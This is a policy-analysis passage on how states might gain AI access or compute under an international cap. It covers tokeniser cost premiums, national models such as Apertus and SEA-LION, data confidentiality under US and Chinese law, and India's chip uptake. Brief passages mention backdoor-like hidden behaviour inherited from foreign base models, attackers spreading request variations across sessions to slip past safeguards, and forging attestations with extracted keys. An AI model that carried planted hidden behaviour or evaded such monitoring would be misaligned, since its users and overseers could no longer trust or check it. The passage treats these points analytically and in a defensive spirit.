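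Retrieval means that software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. It suits law particularly well, because when parliament changes a pension rule, the ministry only has to replace one file. The model still has to read the passage correctly. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on the same articles in 18 languages and found a small average loss in comprehension for lower-resource languages, 0.016 beyond the loss in Portuguese. Han and colleagues found a more serious problem when models had to copy an answer exactly from a passage. In Burmese and Khmer, all but one of the models they compared often gave answers that were not in the text. Some of these errors were harmless, such as Western digits in place of local numerals, but a ministry would have to check for the others.

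Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach facts. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) cites research showing that models learn format and style from few examples but learn new facts slowly, and make up more false ones as they learn them. The ministry's 5,000 past cases could teach a model how its officials write, but the pension rules belong in the documents it retrieves.

Continued pretraining can teach a model both language and facts, but many languages don't have enough text. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia used another model to translate English documents into twelve Indian languages, producing about 2.5 trillion tokens. It made another 327 billion in ten smaller languages and combined translated text with natural Indian text. Translations help a model learn Hindi, but their content still comes from the English documents. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 FLOP for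 further training, a 31-billion-parameter model could process only about 540 billion tokens, a fifth of Nvidia's collection.

The method can also harm languages that nobody meant to change. Xu and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their characters matched a reference translation. Between Apertus 1.0 and 1.5, the smaller model's score for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, rose from 51.4 to 62.2. Its score for translating English into Filipino fell from 60.2 to 47.5, and into Serbian in Cyrillic script from 54.9 to 8.2. The size of the Serbian drop suggests that the model was writing in the Latin alphabet. The upgrade also included new post-training, so continued pretraining may not have caused all of these changes. A state should test a model in its minority languages after every update, whoever trained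 the model.

### Why some languages cost more

A tokeniser is software that cuts text into tokens. Developers commonly build its vocabulary by starting with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens. A Khmer letter takes up three bytes and can remain three tokens if Khmer is rare in the sample.

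The token premium is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its English equivalent. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) measured it on about 2,000 translated news sentences with the tokenisers of widely used models. The last column below applies his results to the earlier allowance of 20,000 tokens a day, enough for about 15,000 English words.

| Language | Lowest premium | Highest premium | What the daily allowance holds, in English words |
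|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) | 10,700 to 15,800 |
| French | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) | 9,500 to 11,500 |
| Arabic | 1.30 (Mistral) | 1.73 (Llama 3) | 8,700 to 11,500 |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) | 3,300 to 11,200 |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) | 1,000 to 6,200 |

The premium also raises the number of chips needed. Câmara found that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 6.8 times as many tokens in Amharic as in English on the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. At that ratio, the ten million users in the earlier example would need about 10,600 chips instead of 1,560 if they all worked in Amharic on the same amount of content. Ten retrieved pages in Amharic would take about 34,000 tokens, more than a user's daily allowance.

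These estimates depend on the text. Câmara puts the token count for Vietnamese at 3.6 times that for English, whereas Han and colleagues found the two close on the same tokeniser. Câmara and Serval also have commercial interests, since Câmara founded a company that develops language models and Serval's company built a French tokeniser. But their test texts and most of the tokenisers are public, so a government can repeat the count for its own languages in an afternoon.

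Long tasks can increase the difference in cost between languages. Many agents send the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts above 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation passes that threshold at step 29 and an English one at step 41. Between those steps, each French request costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

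Token prices from different developers are not directly comparable either. Anthropic's current tokeniser turns Serval's English text into 84,000 tokens, while the other developers' tokenisers produce 52,000 to 54,000. An access guarantee should therefore set the state's allowance by content, for example as a number of pages of a reference text in each official language. A developer with an inefficient tokeniser would then bear the extra cost.

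Running an open model doesn't necessarily avoid the premium. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) found that Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many on the open Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. But the tokeniser for Gemma, another open model, had the lowest premiums for Hindi and Khmer in Serval's test.

Replacing a tokeniser after training is difficult because the model has learned what each token means. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, add single tokens for characters that previously took several. In 12 languages, a small Llama model often reached a similar internal state from the shortened text. This is promising but doesn't show that its answers stay as good. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, the premium fell only from 1.56 to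 1.43. His new French-English tokeniser brought it down to 1.20, but needed 30% more tokens for Spanish and 38% more for German than Mistral's. Any model that used it would also need retraining. Including many languages in the tokeniser from the start would be more efficient, and a treaty could require licensed developers to do this.

### What national programmes have achieved

Apertus is the best documented of the national programmes, which differ in whether they started from a foreign model.

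| Programme | Starting point | Results beside foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | from scratch | 38.5% on INCLUDE-2.0, against 79.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| SEA-LION v4 27B, Singapore | Google's Gemma 3 | 83.8% on mathematics in eight Southeast Asian languages, against 83.6% for Gemma 3 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B, India | from scratch | the developer's own reports for 22 Indian languages |
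| ALLaM 7B, Saudi Arabia | from scratch | 44.4% on an earlier INCLUDE test in 44 languages, against 67.9% for Gemma 3 27B |

The Apertus score comes from the first version and probably understates the model's knowledge, because the 70-billion-parameter model did barely better than the 8-billion one and the test required answers in a strict format. Bias against Apertus is an unlikely explanation, since several people who built the benchmark also worked on the model. But even on questions about Switzerland, the newer Apertus 1.5 70B scored 69.8%, while Gemma 4, with less than half as many parameters, scored 77.8%. Training a model in a country doesn't automatically give it knowledge of that country. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list possible Swiss sources that they did not use in the first version's pretraining.

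Apertus does much better in Romansh. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 beat Gemma 4 by 13 to 22 points when translating from German into five written varieties of the language. Xu and colleagues did not compare it with closed frontier models, which may also translate Romansh well, but their results show that a public programme can outperform a much larger foreign model by paying attention to a language few customers use.

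SEA-LION shows how much a regional model can depend on its foreign base. On science questions in the eight lower-resource languages, SEA-LION and Gemma 3 both scored 71.5%, and Gemma 3 was slightly better at summarising. Singapore would probably improve scores in these languages more by moving to a newer base model than by giving the old one further regional training.

Sarvam's case rests more on efficiency. According to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which introduces a small model trained mainly for Tamil, Sarvam's tokeniser covers all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model uses 2.4 billion parameters for each token, so by the earlier estimate fewer than 40 H100s could in theory serve ten million users. That would leave most of a 1,500-chip allotment free. The estimate doesn't show whether the answers would be good enough, and the developer's own reports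 are weaker evidence of that than a side-by-side test.

ALLaM's score is an average over 44 languages, so it is a poor measure of the model's Arabic. A seven-billion-parameter model that concentrates on Arabic and English could do badly on such a test and still serve Saudi users well.

### Whether fit requires national training

Most of the evidence indicates that a model doesn't have to be trained nationally to fit local languages and norms. Frontier models lead on language and on most local knowledge, even where the national model has more training text from the country. This is plausible because reasoning learned in one language helps in others. The four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested also scored 4 to 10 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English translation, so they have evidently learned from local text too.

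The evidence is limited because exam questions don't show how well a model would handle the widow's letter. The commercial models did worst on the kind of local knowledge that a national archive could supply, so Ghana or Nigeria might improve their answers more by digitising local records than by training a model. Either government could use the records for retrieval immediately and offer them to licensed developers for future training in return for better terms.

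Developers now compete for users in India and Southeast Asia, but if a cap left only two or three licensed companies with assured customers, they would have less reason to spend money on Lao. An access guarantee could require a minimum score in every official language on local questions that the developer has not seen, and lower the price if a model fails. A state with its own chips would depend less on such terms and could train small models for the languages that licensed developers neglect, as the Swiss did for Romansh.

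Control is a stronger reason for national training than accuracy. Câmara warns that a fine-tuned version of a foreign base model can inherit hidden behaviour planted during pretraining, as well as the base model's licence and values. On contested subjects, control matters even if the model is well informed. A developer could change how its next release describes a border war or a religious schism, and the model would follow a government's prompt instructions only as far as the developer's policy allowed.

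A state can also get this control without pretraining a model from scratch. The Swiss team published a charter of principles and trained its models to follow it after pretraining. The final stage raised the smaller model's score on the charter test from 56.8 to 66.7. A state could apply the same method to an open-weight foreign model at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, though the risk of hidden behaviour would remain. Under an access guarantee, the state would need at least the right to fine-tune. For law, retrieval is usually better than pretraining or fine-tuning, because the answers of a national model trained last year may not reflect this year's statutes.

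### Whose norms a national model carries

"Local values" often means a national average, which can describe almost nobody in a divided country. In Nigeria, a token budget also favours some language groups over others. Câmara found that the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 models has a premium of 1.8 for Igbo, 2.2 for Hausa and 3.1 for Yoruba, so the same allowance gives a Yoruba speaker 44% less content than an Igbo speaker. A national tokeniser could narrow or widen this gap, depending on whose text its makers collect.

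Official exam answers are a doubtful standard for judging whether a model reflects local values. Romanou and colleagues include questions on historical interpretation, religion and disputed events, where the correct answer is the one accepted in a given country. A model that scores well has learned what an exam board accepts, which may differ from what families or minorities believe. If a government trains its model on approved textbooks, the model may likewise reflect the education ministry's views rather than theirs.

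Surveys are only a partial check. Daryani and colleagues note that missing answers in the World Values Survey are concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. A government that prevents researchers from asking about religion or homosexuality could claim that its model reflects the nation's views, and nobody would have the data to contradict it.

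In a country that censors information, a foreign model gives people another source, though one with its own biases. A national model gives the censor control over training as well as filters, and omissions in training data are harder to notice than a blocked page. A compute guarantee could require recipients to publish their model's charter, training data and training code, as the Swiss team did. This wouldn't prevent censorship, but researchers abroad could see which newspapers were missing from the data.

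## Keeping government and citizen data confidential

A government must keep the files that officials attach to their questions confidential, even if it publishes the text it trained a model on. For example, a tax official might upload a citizen's return, bank statements and a doctor's letter, and ask a model whether the citizen may pay late. If the model runs on a foreign company's computers, these documents leave the state's control for at least a few seconds, and for a month or more under some terms of service.

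### Where someone can read or keep the file

The request passes through several places where the file is exposed:

1. Transit. The ministry's software encrypts the file before sending it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies industry-standard encryption for data on the way and in storage. Someone tapping the undersea cable can't read the file, but can see its size, the time and the destination. If the answer comes back token by token, the sizes and timing of the packets can also hint at its subject.
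2. Memory. The provider's server decrypts the file, because a large model can't practically work on encrypted text. Whoever controls the server's software could copy it at that moment.
3. Filters. Automated classifiers read the request and the answer for signs of misuse.
4. Logs. As of November 2025, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promised API customers deletion within 30 days, unless the company needed the data to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law.
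5. Human review. If a filter flags the request, an employee of the provider may open it.
6. Fine-tuning data. The pensions ministry's 5,000 past cases stay on the developer's machines while it trains on them, and longer if nobody deletes them. The tuned model may also repeat details from them.
7. Usage patterns. Billing records show which department used how many tokens, and when. If the central bank's use rises tenfold on a Sunday night, a currency trader could guess a good deal without reading a single prompt.

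Logs kept for a month would be a large target. At any time, they would hold 6 × 10^12 tokens from the ten million users in the earlier example, or roughly 24 terabytes of text. That is 40% as much text as the first Apertus models were trained on, and it would fit on one or two large hard drives. If filters wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the country's 100 million daily requests, a foreign company's staff would have reason to open 1,000 innocent requests a day.

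### What the provider's home state can demand

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from any company under American jurisdiction, even if the company stores the data abroad, as the French news site ActuIA explains. Storing a citizen's file in the citizen's own country therefore doesn't protect it from these demands, because the company must hand over the requested data if it can access it.

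Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives American intelligence agencies a separate power. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) describes it as warrantless surveillance of foreigners outside the United States with the compelled help of American communication providers. Cloud companies are among those providers, and AI developers probably are too. Unlike a demand for old records, this power can cover future messages.

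Section 702 lapsed at midnight on 12 June 2026, for the first time since Congress enacted it in 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). The lapse gave foreign governments little relief. Companies must keep handing over material until the surveillance court's yearly authorisation expires, as McDaniel explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The privacy group EPIC says the authorisation ends in March 2027.

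China's equivalent laws are broader as written. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 obliges them to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data. A foreign government would have little chance of contesting such a request in a Chinese court. But these laws apply to companies and people, not to model weights. A ministry that runs an open Chinese model on its own machines sends no data to China unless the surrounding software transmits it.

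### Microsoft's admission and what has changed since

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, PPC Land reports. The inquiry had asked about data from the body that buys for French schools, town halls and local administrations, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

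Eleven months later, an inquiry in the other chamber questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud company AWS, also under oath. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft's testimony is more confident. Corine de Bilbao, who heads its French business, testified that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public body's data to foreign authorities, challenges every request in court, and had once defeated a FISA order. She knew of one disclosure involving a private company in three years. AWS's representative testified that AWS had never given the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States.

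But the legal duty has not changed. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether the companies would have to hand over French data once an American judge upheld the demand. Google's representative said the company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Microsoft and AWS described their safeguards without answering yes or no, and Chatelain took that as a yes. The companies' records are hard to check because American law restricts what they can reveal about FISA requests. Google publishes only ranges, such as 0 to 500.

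Technical and corporate arrangements have changed more than the law. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft can't supply readable data if the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault under confidential computing, or if the data is stored in a cloud certified under SecNumCloud, a French security standard that excludes American-owned operators. Google therefore licensed its technology to S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, and kept only a non-voting observer's seat. S3NS obtained its certificate in December 2025 after five years of work.

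This protects data better than an American company's data centre in Paris would, because Thales answers to French courts. But it depends on a kind of industrial partner that most states don't have. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that localised clouds sold as "sovereignty as a service" can give an appearance of control while deepening dependence. A buyer can test a provider's claim of sovereignty by asking who employs the administrators, who holds the keys and which courts can give those people orders.

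Moving data to another host later can take years. France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud as a two-year stopgap. Six years after the platform's launch, a move to a sovereign host still seemed distant, according to the French Senate's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. Documents the Senate inquiry saw suggest that a French host could have met the security requirements, at a higher cost and after a delay of five to eight months.

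### Why developers want to keep the data

Before June 2026, businesses with a zero-retention agreement could have Anthropic discard each request after answering it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company now keeps prompts and answers from these models for 30 days on every platform. By default, no employee can read them. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic keeps flagged material longer, along with anything the law requires it to keep.

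The reason is that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Spies spread their work over many sessions, and a thief using a stolen access key looks like the customer until someone compares the traffic with the customer's normal use. The extortionists described earlier used one stolen key for about three weeks, a period that a 30-day record would cover.

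The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and expected to lose business if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep zero retention for eligible API customers and previewed automated checks across related requests. The content stays on the customer's machines or in storage locked with the customer's key, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for review because American law requires it to report them.

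Anthropic has since moved towards the same design. In September it offered, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, to let customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials, and sends warnings to the customer's staff. Pogorelec (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, that the system was in public beta.

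For now, the default retention period is still 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company designated on 9 November, and to the earlier versions. Eligible customers can get zero retention for Fable models in internal applications until the new system is ready, but Anthropic may withdraw this option. Foreign governments have no special exemption, so a ministry could either apply for the temporary arrangement like any business or use an older model under older terms. US national security agencies have more confidentiality, since Anthropic can't read requests to the Claude Gov version that the California court described.

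A promise of "the most capable model" can conflict with a country's privacy law. If the law forbids leaving tax files with a foreign company for a month, the state has a right to a model that its tax office cannot lawfully use. An access guarantee should promise both the model and a way to use it that complies with the state's law.

Sending the warnings to the customer works well when the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee, but not when it is the ministry itself. If an interior ministry used a model to track dissidents, Anthropic's new system might deliver the warning to the officials who ordered the tracking. OpenAI would at least receive a category and a severity, though even these can reveal confidential work. For example, a run of biological alerts from a defence laboratory suggests what the laboratory is working on. A treaty could require the most serious warnings to go to an independent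 auditor. The developer would then hold fewer secrets, but one more body would know them.

### Technical remedies, step by step

The simplest protection is zero retention, where the provider deletes both the request and the answer as soon as it has returned the answer. A later order for stored records would then yield almost nothing. But the data is still readable while the server processes it, and an order covering future messages could make the provider start copying them. A ministry also has to trust the provider to delete its data, since it can't inspect the server.

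Customer-held keys protect any data the provider does store. The ministry creates a master key on its own hardware. The provider encrypts each log with a separate key, then has the ministry's hardware encrypt that key with the master key. To read a log, the provider must ask the ministry's hardware to decrypt the log's key, and the ministry can record or refuse the request. This works only if the provider cannot access the master key. AWS's representative told the French inquiry that customers can leave keys with AWS's own service or store them with an outside company such as Thales. An American order to AWS would endanger keys in AWS's own service much more than keys held by an outside company. In either case, the data must be decrypted whenever software analyses it.

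Confidential computing addresses the moment when the data is in use. Google's attested server, described earlier, uses it mainly to hide a model from the ministry that runs it. Here it hides the ministry's data from the company that runs the model:

1. The ministry's software checks attestations from the server's processor and AI chips against an approved version.
2. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed part of the server.
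3. The server decrypts the tax file there, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.
4. If the provider installs different software, the attestations no longer match and the ministry's software stops sending files.

The match proves only that the server runs the approved software. If that software secretly copied every prompt, the attestations would still match, so someone the ministry trusts has to read the code. Few ministries could review every update, but an auditor serving many states could review each version once and publish the approved measurement.

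The loss of speed is usually modest for large models, because encrypting a request takes little work compared with processing it. A request of 2,000 tokens is about 8 kilobytes to encrypt, while the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example performs 4 × 10^14 operations on it. Published tests on the H100 have generally found that large language models slow down by a few per cent, and by more where software keeps moving data between the processor and the AI chip. At 5%, the service for ten million users would need about 80 more chips, costing roughly $2.6 million at 2025 prices.

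The bigger doubt is whether confidential computing is secure enough. Researchers have shown that a person with physical access can place an inexpensive device between a processor and its memory and, on some current designs, extract the keys that sign attestations. A dishonest host with such a key could forge the attestations in step 1. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks like these. But the host owns the building, so a ministry that fears the host's government can't dismiss such attacks. Confidential computing would make mass copying much harder and riskier to hide, but it shouldn't be the only protection for an intelligence service's files.

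A state would want disconnected hosting for files that sensitive, because it keeps prompts, logs and usage patterns out of reach of a foreign order. Google's representative told the French inquiry that its disconnected product is popular in defence and finance. Data can leak from such a system only physically, for example on a failed disk returned to the manufacturer or in a diagnostic file a technician carries out.

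| Arrangement | Order for stored data | Order to copy future data | Usage patterns | Misuse monitoring across requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention | yields readable files | yields readable files | visible to the provider | by the developer |
| Zero retention | yields almost nothing | yields readable files | visible to the provider | limited, unless combined with customer-held logs |
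| Customer-held logs and keys | yields encrypted files | could still work while the data is in use | visible to the provider | automated |
| Confidential computing | yields only what the approved software stores | requires changed software or a physical attack | volume and timing visible | only if the approved software includes it |
| Disconnected hosting | yields nothing from the developer | yields nothing from the developer | hidden from the developer | by the state itself |

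### What a compute guarantee changes

A state that has chips on its own soil and holds a model's weights can run the model without a foreign host. No company abroad then holds its tax records, so the US and China have no company they can compel to hand them over under the CLOUD Act or its Chinese counterparts.

The state is then responsible for protecting the file, and some states do this badly. Russian spies copied identity records from a North African government's technology authority. Domestic storage is also vulnerable to war. AWS's representative told the French inquiry that, within hours of Russia's invasion in February 2022, the company began helping Ukraine move more than ten petabytes of data from 42 public authorities out of reach of attack. A state with its own chips should probably still keep encrypted copies abroad and hold the keys at home.

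When a state rents chips in a foreign cloud, its data is again on a foreign host's machines, and the exposure can be worse than with an API. An official using an API sends one file at a time, but a state training a model may upload whole archives. Confidential computing can protect these too, but encryption is likely to slow training more than it slows answering a question, because training across thousands of chips moves far more data between machines.

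The cap would expose some of the state's work to the treaty's inspectors. Scher and colleagues' draft would let American and Chinese inspectors see the training data of any run above 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters reaches that threshold after about 17 billion tokens, or some 110,000 reports of 300 pages. A ministry could fine-tune on its 5,000 pension cases and stay far below the threshold. But a state that trained a model on decades of tax, court and diplomatic files would have to show them to the two governments it might most want to keep them from. Under an access guarantee, its files would usually be exposed to only one of those governments.

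The state can avoid much of this by training only on public text and keeping confidential files in a retrieval system. If inspectors need to rerun part of a training run on sensitive data, they could use a sealed machine inside the country that reports only whether the results match. Meters on power and network traffic reveal less than training data does, but they can show that a defence ministry's cluster has been running through the night. If the treaty later restricted inference as well, inspectors would want to know what the models were doing, and the state would have to negotiate over access to its prompts too.

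## Whether a state can use what it is given

A state could win good terms on price, supply and secrecy and still gain little from a guarantee if its ministries keep records on paper or its data centre loses power every afternoon. A state's ability to turn AI resources into useful results is called its absorptive capacity. The table lists what each guarantee requires of a state.

| Requirement | Access guarantee | Compute guarantee |
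|---|---|---|
| Connectivity and devices | wherever people use the model | the same, plus a fast link to the data centre |
| Digital records | files the model can read | the same, plus large collections of training text |
| Staff | officials who can tell a good answer from a bad one | the same, plus engineers, researchers and operators |
| Electricity | enough for phones, computers and networks | the same, plus about 1.5 megawatts day and night for 1,500 chips, and cooling |
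| Money for use | tokens or subscriptions | power, repairs, salaries and whatever users pay per hour |
| Organisation | departments willing to change a procedure | the same, plus a body that can allocate chips and run jobs for weeks |

The compute column is longer because a national model also has to be made available to staff such as clerks in the pensions ministry. Even states with advanced systems can lack digital records, and a model can't check a pension claim against a birth certificate that exists only on paper. India has issued digital identity numbers to almost its whole population, but its identity authority told a committee of the Parliament of India in March 2026 that older documents had not been digitised and that some states still issued paper ones.

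### Connectivity, electricity and skills

In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues wrote that about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access. The newest estimate comes from ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, which counts 2 billion people, or 24%, who don't use the internet at all. The average hides a very wide range:

| 2026 estimate | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
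|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over with a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% |
| Mobile data per subscription | 20 GB a month | 3.4 GB a month |

People can use the earlier allowance of 20,000 tokens a day without 5G. It comes to about 80 kilobytes of text a day, or 2.4 megabytes a month, which is less than a thousandth of what a subscriber in a low-income country already uses. A 3G signal can carry that, and 97% of the world's people live within reach of one. Price is a bigger obstacle than the lack of 5G. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target, and that excludes any charge for the model itself.

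People without a phone can still benefit if an official uses the model for them. India runs service centres where staff help citizens with online applications. Guaranteeing access for 50,000 of these staff might reach more poor people than providing ten million personal accounts.

Electricity limits the two guarantees in different ways. About 666 million people lived without it in 2023, most in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the international agencies that track the UN's energy goal. Personal access to a model requires at least some power in every village, whereas a data centre needs a lot of power in one place. A government may find it easier to build one data centre beside a dam than to wire the countryside.

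Figures on skilled staff are the hardest to interpret. A government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house, cites an industry forecast that the country's AI workforce would grow from 600,000–650,000 people in 2022 to more than 1.25 million in 2027. But Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, that India is short of researchers who can design new model architectures or prepare training data. Counts of "AI professionals" include many people who have never trained a large model, so a state should instead count the engineers who have kept a thousand chips running for a month, of whom many countries will have few or none.

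### What India did with subsidised chips

India has plenty of programmers, and its government offers them cheap compute. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with 104 billion rupees for five years, subsidises the rent that approved users pay to private data centres. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reported in March that the programme had 38,231 chips on offer at around 65 rupees an hour. Some of these may not have been running, since in June 2025 the programme had approved 34,333 chips but installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

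Neither the ministry's evidence to the parliamentary committee nor a government reply to Parliament in August gives the share of chips in use. Outside estimates are low but differ. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users and 15,114 busy chips out of about 40,000 in February, or 38%. A month later, TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put the share at a fifth. The estimates may differ because one includes chips that users had reserved but left idle. In October, a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

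The official approval figures also suggest low demand. By August the government had granted 9.3 million chip-hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips running together could supply that in about ten days. It is also close to the 9 million chip-hours that the Swiss team thought a single training run of the larger Apertus would realistically take. The true total is higher if the government counts the 20 foundation models it supports separately, as it may, but users don't necessarily use all the hours they are granted.

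Spending has been slow too. The parliamentary committee found that the mission spent 11% of its budget for 2024–25 and, by the end of December 2025, 32% of its budget for 2025–26. The finance ministry had already cut both budgets by more than half. Over the two years, the mission spent 2.8 billion rupees, less than 3% of its five-year budget.

The reasons have little to do with a lack of programmers:

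- Approval takes time. Applicants need proof of status and a detailed proposal, and start-ups must show previous experience in AI. Requests below 5,000 chip-hours get automatic approval once a month, while a committee reviews anything larger. On H100s at 30% of nominal speed, 5,000 hours yield about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, enough for nearly 300 fine-tuning jobs like the pensions ministry's but far too little to train a competitive model.
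- Users still have to pay. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that vouchers usually cover 40–60% of the cost. TelecomLive lists companies' shortage of money among the causes of low use, along with slow installation and slow allocation.
- Leases are short. Kate says a seven-day limit makes even fine-tuning risky. At 30% of nominal speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,500 H100s almost four weeks, so it would need four leases in a row.
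- Service is unreliable. Subbarao cites past failures at AIRAWAT, an Indian public supercomputer for AI, and says researchers need guaranteed uptime they can plan around.

A state can have idle chips while applicants wait for approval. The Takshashila Institution blames the subsidy itself, because a government that sells below the market price has to ration, and users then wait instead of paying more. It suggests vouchers that users could spend with any cloud company that meets open standards.

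Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 came from government bodies, 76 from start-ups and small firms, and 27 from academia. National AI plans emphasise training, but Kate estimates that more than 60% of start-ups asking for chips want them for inference. Training still consumes about 80% of chip-hours by Kate's estimate, so a few large training projects evidently use most of the hours. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the chips further, on a few strong teams. Subbarao would give researchers working on Indian languages and safety a basic allotment with few formalities, because allocating chips first come, first served favours institutions that are good at writing proposals.

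Data may be a tighter limit than chips. Sahdev (2026) complains in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that compute takes over 40% of the mission's budget although it gets cheaper every year without public help, while nobody but the mission will collect text in India's smaller languages. The point about compute is weaker under a cap, because the Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft could limit chip production and keep prices high, but the point about language data still applies.

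Evidence from other regions is thinner. Europe's AI factories, which give firms and researchers time on public supercomputers under the EuroHPC programme, mostly publicise their machines and the hours they grant. Commercial projects in Africa, such as Cassava Technologies' planned network of AI data centres, mostly publicise the number of chips they intend to install. Neither figure shows how busy the machines are. A compute guarantee should require recipients to publish every quarter how many chips have power, how many hours users reserved and how many hours they used.

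### From 1,500 chips to the work of 420

Low use and poor power multiply each other:

useful chips = chips delivered × share of time with power × share of those hours that users fill

If the state has 1,500 chips, power 70% of the time and users for 40% of those hours, it gets the work of 420 chips (1,500 × 0.7 × 0.4). These percentages are illustrative, though 40% is close to the higher of the two Indian estimates. The calculation leaves out the losses described earlier, which occur because a busy chip runs below its nominal speed.

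| Change | Useful chips | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | |
| 150 more chips | 462 | 42 |
| Power 80% of the time | 480 | 60 |
| Users fill 50% of the hours | 525 | 105 |
| Power all the time | 600 | 180 |
| Users fill 80% of the hours | 840 | 420 |

Raising use by ten percentage points adds 105 useful chips, more than raising power by ten points would, because use starts from a lower base. To get the same gain from hardware, the state would have to buy 375 more chips for about $12 million, which is much more than a faster approval office would cost.

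But power is probably the quickest to fix. Running the site on diesel for the missing 30% of the year would take about 3,900 megawatt-hours, or $1.4 million in fuel if generation costs 35 cents a kilowatt-hour. That would bring the total to 600 useful chips, a gain that would otherwise require over 600 more chips and $20 million. The formula assumes that users would fill the same share of the extra hours, so a generator would add nothing if they had only a fixed amount of work.

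If power is available 70% of the time, frequent cuts can reduce useful training time well below that. Suppose a team saves its model every hour and needs half an hour to restart, so each cut loses about an hour of work. With one long cut a day, the chips do useful training 66% of the time. With six short cuts of the same total length, that falls to 45%. Batteries that cover short cuts would therefore help a training team more than they would help a ministry that uses the chips to answer questions.

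In the catch-up formula, reducing a state's yearly training run to 28% of its original size adds ln(1/0.28) / ln(3), or about 1.2 years, to the time the state needs to reach today's frontier. An expected wait of 4.2 years would become 5.4 years.

### Why weak capacity favours access

A state that lacks power and engineers will usually get results sooner from a licensed model. The developer has already found the data, hired the researchers and kept the chips running, so the state can spend its few skilled people on digitising pension records and training clerks. It also loses less money if demand is low. If only three million of the ten million expected users turn up, a state that pays by the token pays only for what those three million use. Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Spread over four years, the $47 million allotment costs almost $12 million a year, and at 28% use about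 $8.5 million of that goes to unused capacity.

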